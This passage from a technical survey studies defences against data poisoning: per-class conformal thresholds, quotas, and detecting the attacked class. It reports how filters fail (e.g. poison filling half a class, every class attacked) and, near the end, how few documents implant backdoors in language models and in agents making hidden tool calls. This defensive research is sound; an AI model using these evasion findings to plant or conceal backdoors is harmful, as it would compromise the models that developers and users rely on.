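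The defender can make night photographs a separate category and limit how often the filter removes clean ones, but can't usefully set such a limit for every possible image. Vovk proved that a limit for each input is useless when no exact input is likely to recur. A filter that removes clean samples with probability at most α for every possible image, whatever the data distribution, would also remove a mislabeled image with probability at most α.

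### When the class proportions change

The thresholds in the two-class example came from data that was 90% A. Suppose the defender uses them on a new inspected set with equal numbers of clean A and B samples, and the score distribution within each class is unchanged. The pooled threshold still removes 3.5% of A and 18.7% of B, but the overall loss is now the average of the two, or 11%. In a set of 10,000 clean samples, the defender loses about 1,100 instead of 500. The separate thresholds still remove 5% of each class, and therefore 5% of the whole set.

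The proof doesn't depend on how common each class is, because step 2 swaps samples only within a class. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* assumes that all the data is exchangeable, which rules out a change in class proportions, but *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* requires exchangeability only within each class.

This makes reference data easier to collect. A defender can take equal numbers from every class and keep the guarantee, even if the class sizes in the inspected set are very unequal. With a pooled threshold, the same balanced reference set could double the loss of clean data in the earlier example of cars and trucks. The samples within each class must still be exchangeable.

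Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect on images that a deployed classifier receives. Their detectors flag images unlike anything in the training data. In one test, they scored CIFAR-10 images by the classifier's highest output, treating low values as suspicious, and set the cut-off to flag 5% of ordinary images. The false alarm rate differed widely between classes when they all shared one cut-off, but stayed close to 5% in each class when they had separate cut-offs on the same scores.

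Guarrera and colleagues then simulated thousands of random changes in the class mix. With a single cut-off, larger changes pushed the overall false alarm rate further from 5%. They put the typical drift at about one percentage point, much less than in the two-class example. They warn that even this drift can cause many more false alarms, because most incoming images are ordinary.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found a larger imbalance in rejection rates between images of healthy tissue and images of known abnormalities. A single cut-off that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy samples but a significant share of the known abnormal ones. The researchers switched to a separate percentile for each class.

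Both studies choose each image's threshold by the class a model predicts, because new images have no labels. Training data has labels, and a defender should normally use them. Grouping by predicted class would compare a cat labelled "dog" with other cats, which could hide the wrong label.

### An early filter with a threshold for each class

Filters for poisoned data used a separate threshold for each class years before the recent work on conformal filtering. In 2018, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues described one such filter in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. The defender checks a small amount of data by hand, uses it to build an outlier detector for each label, and sets each detector's threshold at a high percentile of the trusted samples' scores, such as the 99th. The filter then removes any untrusted sample that scores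 above the threshold for its label.

The researchers tried five scores, including the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour and the local outlier factor. The attack moved each poisoned point to wherever it would do the most damage to a linear classifier. The attack did not require the points to stay close to real data, so many ended up far from it.

The experiments tested the filter on Spambase, with 200 training emails, and on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with 800 training images. The table gives the classifier's test error when the filter used neighbour distance and set its threshold at the 99th percentile. The poisoned points equalled 20% of the original training set.

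| Dataset | No poison, no filter | No poison, filter | Poison, no filter | Poison, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 11.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter prevented nearly all the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST, and did little harm when there was no poison. Among the outlier scores, the local outlier factor gave the lowest error on Spambase, 11.1%, but did worse than the others on MNIST. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating density in 784 dimensions.

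Label flipping was harder to stop. When the attacker flipped the labels of randomly chosen Spambase emails, again at 20%, the error was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it. A flipped email is still a real email, so it looks less extreme than a point the attacker has moved. Flipping did less damage than the stronger attack without the filter, but more with it.

The filter computes each class's percentile threshold from the same trusted samples used to build the detector, so it doesn't have the conformal guarantee. The detector may give those samples lower outlier scores than it gives new clean samples, which would make the threshold too low. The Spambase experiment also used only 200 trusted emails. About 80 of them would have been spam, which is too few for a conformal threshold at 1%.

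Müller and colleagues later tested the filter on seven small datasets, each with 10% poison from an attack on neural networks. The error rates they reported appear to be shares of the whole dataset, since random removal misses 9% when only 10% is poisoned. If so, the filter missed 36% of the poison on average with neighbour distance and 31% with the local outlier factor. It missed none on two kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, but 97% and 75% on Spambase.

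The share of clean data removed also varied. With neighbour distance and a threshold meant to keep 99% of clean samples, the filter removed about 14% of them on one set of MNIST digits. Reusing the trusted samples could explain part of this excess. Müller and colleagues were comparing the filter with their own defence, and they used different Spambase features and a different attack, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they show that the filter's success on Spambase depended on the setup.

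### TOFD's class-calibrated threshold

*TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each class in split federated learning. Here, many clients keep their own data and run the first layers of a shared network. They send the resulting activations and labels to a server, which runs the remaining layers. A malicious client can poison its inputs, labels, activations or model weights.

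For each class, the server first looks for clients whose activations differ from those it has previously accepted as clean. It then scores the individual samples that those clients sent for that class, using their distance from the class average, adjusted for how much the class varies in each direction. It removes the samples that score above

τ = Q3 + (1 + m) × IQR

Q3 is the score that 75% of the trusted clients' samples in the class fall below, and IQR is the gap between the 25% and 75% points. The number m depends on how much the class's distribution can shift when the server leaves out one trusted client. The class with the smallest shift gets an m of 0, the class with the largest gets 1, and the others fall in between. Classes that vary more between honest clients therefore get more lenient thresholds.

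This rule adapts to each class but doesn't remove the same share of clean data from each. Suppose a server applied it to the two classes with exponential scores, with B's scores shifted more than A's. The threshold would be 2.49 for A, removing 8.3% of its clean samples, and 7.17 for B, removing 2.8%. A conformal threshold is set from the ranks of the scores, so it would limit both shares to the same α.

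Xie and colleagues tested the effect of the class-calibrated threshold by replacing it with a global average. One in five clients was malicious and poisoned both its inputs and its activations. The table gives the trained model's accuracy when data was spread evenly across clients and when it was not.

| Dataset and data split | Threshold for each class | Global average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
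| MNIST, even | 85.8% | 83.7% | 2.1 points |
| MNIST, uneven | 81.8% | 78.5% | 3.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 78.0% | 75.2% | 2.8 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 74.8% | 71.6% | 3.2 points |

The differences are larger than the reported standard deviations, which were below one point. Discarding everything from the suspicious clients, instead of filtering their samples, caused a much larger drop of between 8.6 and 11.3 points.

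The comparison changes how strict the filter is as well as whether each class has its own threshold. In the two-class example, the thresholds of 3.00 and 5.99 average about 4.5. Using 4.5 for both classes would remove 2.1% of the clean data instead of 5%, and would catch less poison than the pooled threshold of 3.36. Xie and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the global average lost more clean data, caught less poison, or both. The threshold also affects later scores, because the server updates its record of each class from the samples it keeps.

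### Confident learning

Thresholds for each class are also common in searches for ordinary labelling mistakes. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) use a classifier to estimate how likely each label is for each example, with cross-validation so that no model scores an example it was trained on. The threshold for a class is the average probability the classifier gives that class among the examples carrying its label.

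An example probably belongs to another class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the method picks the class with the highest probability. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for dogs and 0.4 for wolves. An image labelled "dog" has a dog probability of 0.55 and a wolf probability of 0.45. Dog is the more probable class, but only the wolf probability reaches its threshold, so the method flags the label as wrong. Another image is labelled "wolf", with probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for wolf. The more probable class differs from the label, but neither probability reaches its threshold, so the method keeps the image.

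Confident learning's thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others, as separate conformal thresholds do. But confident learning uses the threshold of the class an example may really belong to, while a class-conditional filter uses the threshold of the example's given label. Confident learning also sets its thresholds with an average instead of a rank on trusted data, so it doesn't limit how many correct labels it discards. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that a percentile could replace the average but leave this to future work.

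A simpler rule uses the same probabilities but removes every example whose label differs from the classifier's best guess. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, a model trained on data filtered with the class thresholds reached 90.9% to 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.4% to 90.2% for the simpler rule. With 40% wrong, the gap was about three points. Without any cleaning, accuracy was around 79% at 20% wrong and 59% at 40% wrong.

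The gain nearly disappeared in one test on Amazon reviews, where 79% of the labels were five stars. After 50 passes through a training set of one million reviews, the two rules gave accuracies of 90.1% and 90.0%, although the class thresholds removed about 45,000 fewer reviews.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels with a precision of 67% to 70%, so it also flagged about 10% of the correctly labelled images. A conformal filter with α at 5% would limit that loss to 5% but would need trusted data.

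Confident learning assumes that the chance of an example being mislabeled depends only on its true class. An attacker can instead choose which examples to mislabel, and can shift the thresholds by adding wrong labels. The method may also miss backdoor poison, because a classifier that has learned the trigger will predict the poisoned labels.

### Separating the threshold from the score

Vovk's email experiment and the tests by Guarrera and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the threshold. Both compare one threshold with several on the same kind of score and find that separate thresholds even out the errors across classes, but they use only clean data. Confident learning holds the classifier's probabilities fixed, but it is compared with taking the classifier's best guess rather than with a pooled threshold. The 2018 filter has no version with a pooled threshold, so its results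 reflect the combined effect of the scores, the separate detectors and the thresholds.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) keeps the threshold rule and changes the score instead. It examines attacks that alter only labels, such as relabelling trucks as deer in CIFAR-10. The neighbour score measures how often a sample's neighbours have a different label, and the class score compares the sample with a typical example of each class. With 1,000 trusted samples and a false positive rate of 2%, the neighbour score caught 75.0% of the poison and the class score caught 98.5%. The gap was smaller with a looser threshold that allowed 5% false positives, where they caught 93.5% and 99.3%.

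A filter can account for differences between classes in either the score or the threshold. Replacing each score with its class-conditional p-value and removing every sample at or below α gives the same filter as separate thresholds. In the two-class example, halving every B score would make a single threshold of 3.00 remove 5% of both classes. Separate thresholds therefore make less difference when the score already adjusts for how much each class varies, as TOFD's does.

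None of these studies compares pooled and separate thresholds on poisoned training data using the same outlier score and removing the same total amount of clean data. Such a test would have to report the detection rate for each class, because the overall rate could rise or fall depending on which class the attacker chose.

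## Small classes and the class under attack

Class-specific thresholds work only if each class has enough trusted samples to set its own. If a class has too few, the filter keeps everything in it, including poison. Poisoned samples also tend to share a single label, so they can be rare in the dataset as a whole and still make up a large share of one class.

### How many reference samples a class needs

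The smallest possible p-value in a class with n_c reference samples is 1/(n_c + 1), so the filter can remove samples from that class only if n_c is at least 1/α − 1.

| Alpha | Minimum per class | Total for 10 classes | Total for 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 19 | 190 | 3,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 | 19,800 |

Suppose a defender has 100 trusted samples, ten from each of ten classes. The smallest possible class-conditional p-value is 1/11, or 9.1%, so with alpha at 5% the filter removes nothing, however extreme a sample's score. It still meets its guarantee, because it removes no clean data. If only one class has too few trusted samples for the filter to work, an attacker who knows which one can give all the poisoned samples that label.

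A class with only the minimum number of reference samples has an unstable threshold. With 19 reference samples and alpha at 5%, the threshold is the highest reference score, so a single sample sets it. The false positive rate follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. It exceeds 10% for 13.5% of reference sets. In a dataset with 200 such classes, about 27 would lose more than a tenth of their clean samples.

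A few more reference samples can make the filter catch less poison. With 20 to 38 reference samples, the threshold is still the highest score, which tends to rise as the reference set grows. At 38, the filter removes only 2.6% of the clean data on average. At 39, the threshold can drop to the second-highest score, and the average returns to 5%.

Randomised p-values avoid these jumps. Ignoring ties, the defender replaces the 1 added to the numerator with a random number between 0 and 1. With ten reference samples, a sample that outscores all of them gets a p-value anywhere from 0 to 9.1%, so a filter with alpha at 5% removes it 55% of the time. The clean loss is exactly 5% on average, but even the most extreme poisoned sample has a 45% chance of staying. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) proposes fitting a smooth curve to the reference scores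 and reading p-values from its tail. This removes both the minimum p-value and the randomness, but the guarantee becomes an approximation that holds only for large reference sets, and with ten scores the tail of the curve is largely a guess.

### Grouping similar classes

A defender can also combine classes whose clean scores look alike. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for predicting labels in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*. Rejecting a true label in their setting corresponds to removing a clean sample in ours. They showed that a single threshold for all classes was inadequate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With alpha at 10%, it rejected the true label for 49.2% of water jugs but only 0.8% of flamingos.

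Their method has four steps:

1. Split the reference set at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, from the median up to the quantile that matters for alpha.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles using k-means. Set aside any class with too few samples to estimate the top quantile.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold for each group. Use the pooled threshold for the classes set aside.

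The usual guarantee holds for each group as a whole. For a single class, the limit on clean losses is α + ε instead of α, where ε is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between two classes in the same group in the share of their clean samples above that cut-off. The defender doesn't know ε, and it matters most when α is small. With α at 1% and ε at 4%, a class could lose 5% of its clean data.

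The next table shows the results on ImageNet with alpha at 10%. Each figure is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's error rate and 10%.

| Average reference samples per class | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds | Grouped thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With ten samples per class, separate thresholds were less accurate than a pooled one. Ding and colleagues recommend a pooled threshold below about ten samples per class, grouping classes from about 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100. With alpha at 1%, the minimum number of samples rises from 9 to 99, so these boundaries would probably be much higher.

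Grouping helps most when there are many classes. With ten classes of 20 reference samples each, the researchers' rule for choosing the number of groups gives one group, which is the same as a pooled threshold. The smallest classes also get the pooled threshold, so grouping doesn't help the classes with the least data.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, instead take a weighted average of each class's own threshold and the pooled one. This doubles the limit on the overall error rate to 2α, although the rate stayed close to α in their experiments. If a class has too few samples for its own threshold, they substitute the highest possible score. This works for scores based on probabilities, which can't exceed 1, but not for distances, which have no maximum. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets the weight by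 group size, giving the pooled threshold more weight for smaller groups.

### Classes with no reference samples

In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) estimate thresholds for classes that have no reference samples. For the other classes, they measure how far each class's threshold lies from the pooled one, then fit a regression that predicts this gap from properties of the classifier's final-layer weights, such as how close a class's weights are to those of competing classes.

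They tested the method on ImageNet classes whose reference samples they had deleted. It lowered the worst class's error rate by 5.8 percentage points, 42% of the improvement possible with access to the test labels. The predictions were too rough to use in full, so the method applied only about a tenth of each predicted correction. Its guarantee covers only the overall error rate. In a poisoning filter, the attacker can also influence the weights that set the target class's threshold if the classifier was trained on the inspected set.

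*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) calculates how much evidence a guarantee for a new class would need. It treats classes as random draws from a larger population and counts classes instead of samples. Suppose a threshold would flag every clean sample in a fraction α of all classes, and none in the rest. The chance that m tested classes include none of the flagged ones is (1 − α)^m. To get this chance below 5%, a defender must test at least 14 classes when α is 20%, 29 when it is 10%, and 59 when it is 5%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a defender with no trusted frog images has at most nine other classes to learn from, however many images each contains.

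### Rescaling scores before pooling

If classes differ mainly in the size of their clean scores, the defender can divide each score by its class's typical score and then set a pooled threshold. Every reference sample helps set that threshold, but the defender must estimate the typical scores from separate data.

Suppose there are 100 equally common classes with one reference sample each, and the defender divides every score by the reference score for its class. Every reference score becomes 1. A clean inspected sample has an even chance of scoring above 1, which gives it a p-value of 1/101. With alpha at 1%, the filter would remove half of the clean data. *SimplexUQ* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove that estimating the scale and the threshold from the same samples can break the guarantee.

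*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a safe version. The defender reserves part of each class's trusted data to estimate the scale, applies the same estimation rule in every class, and calibrates only on the remaining samples. With 20 trusted samples in each of ten classes, the defender could use ten per class to estimate the scale and pool the other 100 for calibration. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, compared with 1/21 if each class used all 20 of its samples for its own threshold.

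In exchange, the defender gives up the guarantee for each class. Even if rescaling gives two classes the same mean and standard deviation, a single cut-off can remove far more clean data from the class whose scores have the longer tail. As with any pooled threshold, the class mix of the reference set also has to match that of the clean inspected data.

### Reusing trusted samples

Many filters need trusted data both to build the anomaly score and to calibrate it. If a class has 20 trusted samples, an even split leaves ten for calibration, which is too few with alpha at 5%. Leave-one-out calibration uses all 20 for both steps. The defender builds the score 20 times, each time leaving out one sample and then scoring it. These 20 scores form the reference set, so the smallest p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. Cross-conformal calibration builds fewer models because it leaves out a larger group each time,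 such as a tenth of the samples.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) compared these methods with an ordinary split on ten datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset of 223 samples, ten-fold cross-conformal calibration raised one anomaly detector's detection rate from 17.4% to 64.5%. Reuse usually helped on small datasets, with exceptions such as another breast-cancer dataset, where the local outlier factor's detection rate fell from 51.9% to 16.8%. Hennhöfer and Preisach ran leave-one-out calibration only on datasets with fewer than 1,000 samples because it requires one model per sample.

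The guarantee is also less secure. Thai and Nguyen point out that each leave-one-out reference score comes from a model fitted to one sample fewer than the model that scores the inspected data, so the two kinds of score aren't strictly exchangeable. In their tests on photographs of manufactured objects, a leave-one-out threshold from four images had a false positive rate of 34.1% instead of the intended 20%. Most of the excess may come from the noise they added to the inspected images but not to the reference images.

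Drawing repeated random subsets can produce any number of reference scores from a small dataset. Hennhöfer and Preisach tried this with a target of at most 20% clean samples among those removed. On one dataset, clean samples made up less than 10% of those removed with up to 400 reference scores, but 22% to 24% with 500 or more. They attribute this to an anomaly score that barely separated normal samples from outliers. The extra scores made smaller p-values possible, but they came from the same few hundred samples, so they added little information.

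### How poison concentrates in one class

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 samples in ten equal classes, and an attacker alters 500 samples from nine of them and gives them the tenth label. Poison is 1% of the dataset, but the target class now has 5,500 samples, of which 9.1% are poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, gives the general formula:

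share of the target class that is poisoned = p / (q + p)

where p is the poison's share of the whole dataset and q is the share that the target class had before the attack.

| Poison in the dataset | Poison in the target class, 10 equal classes | Poison in the target class, 200 equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

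When a dataset has many classes, a small amount of poison can outnumber the clean samples in the target class. A centroid or cluster computed from the inspected samples may then represent the poison better than the clean data.

### A threshold or a quota

A threshold set on trusted data doesn't limit how many samples the filter can remove from a class. If all 500 poisoned samples score above the threshold, the filter removes them all. With alpha at 5%, it also removes about 250 of the 5,000 clean samples in the target class.

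A quota instead removes a fixed share of each class in the inspected set, such as the 5% with the highest scores. In the target class, this removes 275 samples, so at least 225 of the 500 poisoned samples remain. The table compares the rules for a score that ranks every poisoned sample above every clean one.

| Rule | Poison removed | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted threshold for each class, alpha at 5% | 500 | about 2,475 |
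| Top 5% of each class | 275 | 2,225 |
| Top 5% of the whole dataset | 500 | 2,000 |

The per-class quota misses nearly half of the poison because it removes the same share of samples from each of the nine clean classes as from the attacked one. To catch all 500 poisoned samples, the defender would have to raise the quota to 9.1% in every class.

Tamang's experiments show the effect on real images. The dataset was 4,708 small chest X-rays, labelled as normal or pneumonia. The poisoned images were pneumonia X-rays with a white square added and the label changed to normal. One detection rule flagged an image only if activation clustering flagged it and its spectral score was in the top 10% of its class. In a run with 235 poisoned images, the "normal" class had 1,449 images, so its top 10% held 145. All 145 were poisoned, but the rule missed the other 90 poisoned images. Clustering alone caught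 all 235 with no false positives.

Tamang also replaced every spectral score with its rank within its class before calculating the AUC. As poison rose from 1% to 5% and then 10% of the X-rays, the AUC fell from 98.6% to 94.0% and 89.4%. Most of this decline comes from the ranking, because the top-ranked images in the clean class get the same ranks as the poison. Even a score that perfectly separated poison from clean images within each class would give AUCs of about 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0% after ranking.

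### Finding the attacked class first

Concentrating the poison in one class can also help the defender by making that class stand out. Suppose a filter with alpha at 5% catches 400 of the 500 poisoned samples in the earlier example. It removes about 650 of the 5,500 samples in the target class, or 11.8%, compared with about 5% in the others. Such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 reference samples per class, but with only 19, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the nine clean classes also loses at least 11.8% of its samples.

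A defender who knows which class is under attack can filter only that class and keep everything in the others. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, measured the benefit on 85,511 one-second recordings of speech in 12 classes. In their main attack, they added a quiet clap to a tenth of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words and relabelled those recordings "left". The poisoned recordings outnumbered the real examples of "left" by about three to two.

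Their filter first trains a model on the recordings without using the labels, so that similar sounds get similar feature vectors. It then sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters and discards any whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. A second round of clustering refines the result. The filter has no conformal threshold, so there is no limit set in advance on how many clean recordings it discards.

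| Defence | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% | 86.91% |
| Filter all classes | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% | 91.37% |
| Filter only "left" | 99.72% | 0.26% | 5.15% | 94.93% |

Filtering only one class discarded about 95% less clean data. The higher attack success rate may be due to chance, since both versions removed the same poisoned recordings. In repeated runs that each left 54 randomly chosen poisoned recordings in the training set, the success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

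Choosing the wrong class does much more harm. When the poison came from the smaller class "no", there were only about 300 poisoned recordings, and the filter discarded more recordings from another class. The defence therefore cleaned that class, and all the poison stayed in "left". The attack then succeeded 97.53% of the time, compared with 0.25% when the defence filtered every class. Comparing the share removed from each class, instead of the number, would have made the attacked class easier to spot, although small clean classes can also lose large shares.

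With the clap at 50% volume instead of 10%, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poison, even when it covered every class. The louder claps probably made the poisoned recordings cluster together, so "left" became the majority label in their clusters.

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, look for attacked classes without any trusted data. Their method assumes a fixed trigger and works as follows:

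1. Train a very small network on the inspected set. It should learn a simple trigger well but real images poorly.
2. In each class, take the 20 images that the network classifies most confidently as suspects.
3. Find the pixel that most affects the network's decisions on the suspects. Test whether its influence differs between the suspects and the images that the network classifies least confidently.
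4. For each class that fails the test, reconstruct a trigger from pixels that influence the decision and vary little between suspects.
5. Paste the trigger onto images from other classes. If the network often assigns them to the suspected class, train a detector to find the trigger in that class.

The test in step 3 uses a 1% significance level, but it probably flags more than 1% of clean classes because the method chooses the pixel for its influence on those same suspects. Step 5 gives the defender a second check before removing anything.

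The researchers compared their defence with SCAn, which splits each class into two groups and uses a small clean dataset. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, for BadNets attacks that poisoned 10% of the data.

| Dataset and attack | Variance-based defence | SCAn |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target class | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, every class a target | 93.6% | 0% |
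| Tiny ImageNet, one target class | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, every class a target | 66.5% | 0% |

Attacking every class spreads the poison out, so it makes up about a tenth of each class instead of half or more of one. SCAn looks for a class unlike the others, so it has little to find when all of them are attacked. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that it fails once at least half of the classes are poisoned. Their own defence also performed poorly against faint triggers in this setting, finding none of the poison on Tiny ImageNet when the trigger was 90% transparent.

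Having few classes also makes it hard to tell which one is unusual. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) measures the smallest change to a model's internal features that will move inputs into each class. It flags a class if this change is too many standard deviations below the average for all classes. With ten classes, none can be more than three standard deviations below the average, so a stricter cut-off could never flag anything. The paper recommends choosing the cut-off for each dataset.

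Even when the defender correctly identifies the class under attack, nearly all the clean examples lost to filtering come from that class. Yang and colleagues report that after filtering with SCR, overall accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what a perfect filter would give, but some classes still lost accuracy.

Tamang's clustering detector splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one for removal only if it holds at most 35% of the class. With 10% of the X-rays poisoned, poison made up 28.0% of the target class. The detector caught between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false positives.

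On CIFAR-10, the same rule caught 96.0% of the poison when poison made up a third of the target class. When poison made up half of it, the detector flagged nothing in any class in any of five runs, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The 35% limit probably explains this failure, because two equal clusters would both exceed it.

The spectral score failed in the same test, with an AUC of 54.5%. Tamang does not explain why, but one likely cause is that the score squares each sample's distance from the class mean along a single direction. When half of the class is poisoned, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both get similar scores.

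The clustering detector also raised false alarms on CIFAR-10 with no poison. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, it flagged nothing in three, but flagged 3.46% (1,731) and 3.00% (1,499) of the images in the other two. If the flagged images in each run all came from one class of 5,000, they made up 34.6% and 30.0% of that class, both under the detector's 35% limit. A false positive rate of about 3% could therefore mean losing about a third of one clean class.

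## Deciding how much to remove

Removing more samples catches more poison but also discards more clean data. The conformal guarantee limits how much clean data is lost at any alpha, but it doesn't determine which alpha is best. That depends on how well the score separates poison from clean data and how much harm the remaining poison can do, and defenders usually don't know either one.

### The arithmetic of removal

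Let e be the share of the inspected set that is poisoned, and let c and d be the shares of clean and poisoned samples that the filter keeps. The retained contamination is then

e·d / ((1 − e)·c + e·d)

Wang derives this formula for trimmed reference data, but it applies equally to training data. Suppose 1% of 100,000 samples are poisoned, and the filter keeps 95% of the clean samples and 10% of the poisoned ones. It removes 900 poisoned samples and 4,950 clean ones, so its precision is 15%. The 100 poisoned samples that stay make up 0.11% of the remaining 94,150.

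If c and d are equal, the filter shrinks the dataset but leaves the share of poison unchanged. If d is larger than c, the share of poison rises. Wang tested three common outlier detectors on US census records, with Californian records as the clean data and records from Texas, New York and Florida as the contamination. The detectors kept about 95% of each group, so contamination stayed at 20%.

When the score does separate the two groups, each further increase in alpha removes more clean samples for every poisoned sample it catches. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. The table shows the effect of raising alpha on 100,000 samples with 1% poison. The last column gives the number of extra clean samples lost for each extra poisoned sample caught, compared with the row above.

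| Alpha | Clean samples removed | Poisoned samples kept | Retained contamination | Extra clean lost per extra poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 536 | 0.54% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 990 | 250 | 0.25% | 3 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 88 | 0.09% | 24 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 43 | 0.05% | 110 |
| 20% | 19,800 | 15 | 0.02% | 360 |

A defender should stop raising alpha when catching one more poisoned sample is no longer worth losing more clean samples. In practice the defender can't make this table, because that requires knowing what scores the poisoned samples get.

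The defender can use the number of samples removed to estimate roughly how much poison the filter caught. In the first example, the filter removes 5,850 samples, while a clean dataset would lose about 5,000 with alpha at 5%, which suggests about 850 poisoned samples. With 1,000 reference samples, however, the false positive rate varies by about 0.7 percentage points, or 700 samples, from one reference set to another, so an excess of 850 could easily be chance. With 10,000 reference samples, the variation falls to about 220 samples.

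### How removal distorts the clean data

A filter also changes the mix of the clean data it keeps. Wang gives an identity for the size of this change. Applied to any yes-or-no property of a clean sample, such as whether a photograph was taken at night, it becomes

share after filtering − share before = Cov(property, kept) / c

The covariance is negative if the filter removes samples with the property more often than other samples. Suppose 10% of the clean photographs are night scenes, and the filter removes 5% of the clean data overall but 30% of the night scenes. The covariance is 0.07 − 0.10 × 0.95 = −0.025. Dividing by 0.95 gives −0.026, so night scenes fall from 10% of the clean data to 7.4%.

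This distortion occurs even when the dataset contains no poison. It disappears only if the filter's decisions are unrelated to the property. An ideal score would therefore separate poison from clean data but rank the clean samples in an order unrelated to anything the model needs to learn. An outlier score can't fully do this because it ranks clean samples by how unusual they are.

Wang's simulations separate the distortion that trimming causes in clean data from the effect of contamination. He used reference data with 20% contamination to set prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Without trimming, they contained it 87.1% of the time. Trimming that kept 99% of the clean data raised the figure to 89.5%, close to the 89.8% achieved with entirely clean data. Trimming that kept 95% raised it only to 88.6%. Both cut-offs removed nearly all the contamination,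 so the stricter one only distorted the clean data more.

### When poison is rare

Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate removes 225 of them, along with about 100,000 clean documents. Only about 0.2% of the removed documents are poisoned.

To raise precision to 50% at the same detection rate, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.002%. A conformal filter needs at least 44,000 trusted documents to set a threshold that strict, and 90% of the poison would have to score higher than nearly all of them.

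Low precision may be acceptable, though. The defender in this example loses 1% of the data, which a developer with 10 million documents can probably spare. Twenty-five poisoned documents remain, and whether that is too many depends on how much poison the attack needs.

### How much poison an attack needs

For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor and 100 were not. For their main experiments, they trained 72 models, each on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The same 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although their share of the standard training set was about 20 times larger for the smallest.

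The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested this pattern on AI agents that learn to make hidden tool calls. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Success was rare at 750, even though poison made up as much as 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

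Cutting the poisoned examples from 1,200 to 600 would probably stop SilentCall's backdoor, but cutting them from 5,000 to 2,500 probably wouldn't. Discarding clean data by mistake would make the model less useful, but it wouldn't make the remaining poisoned examples much more effective.

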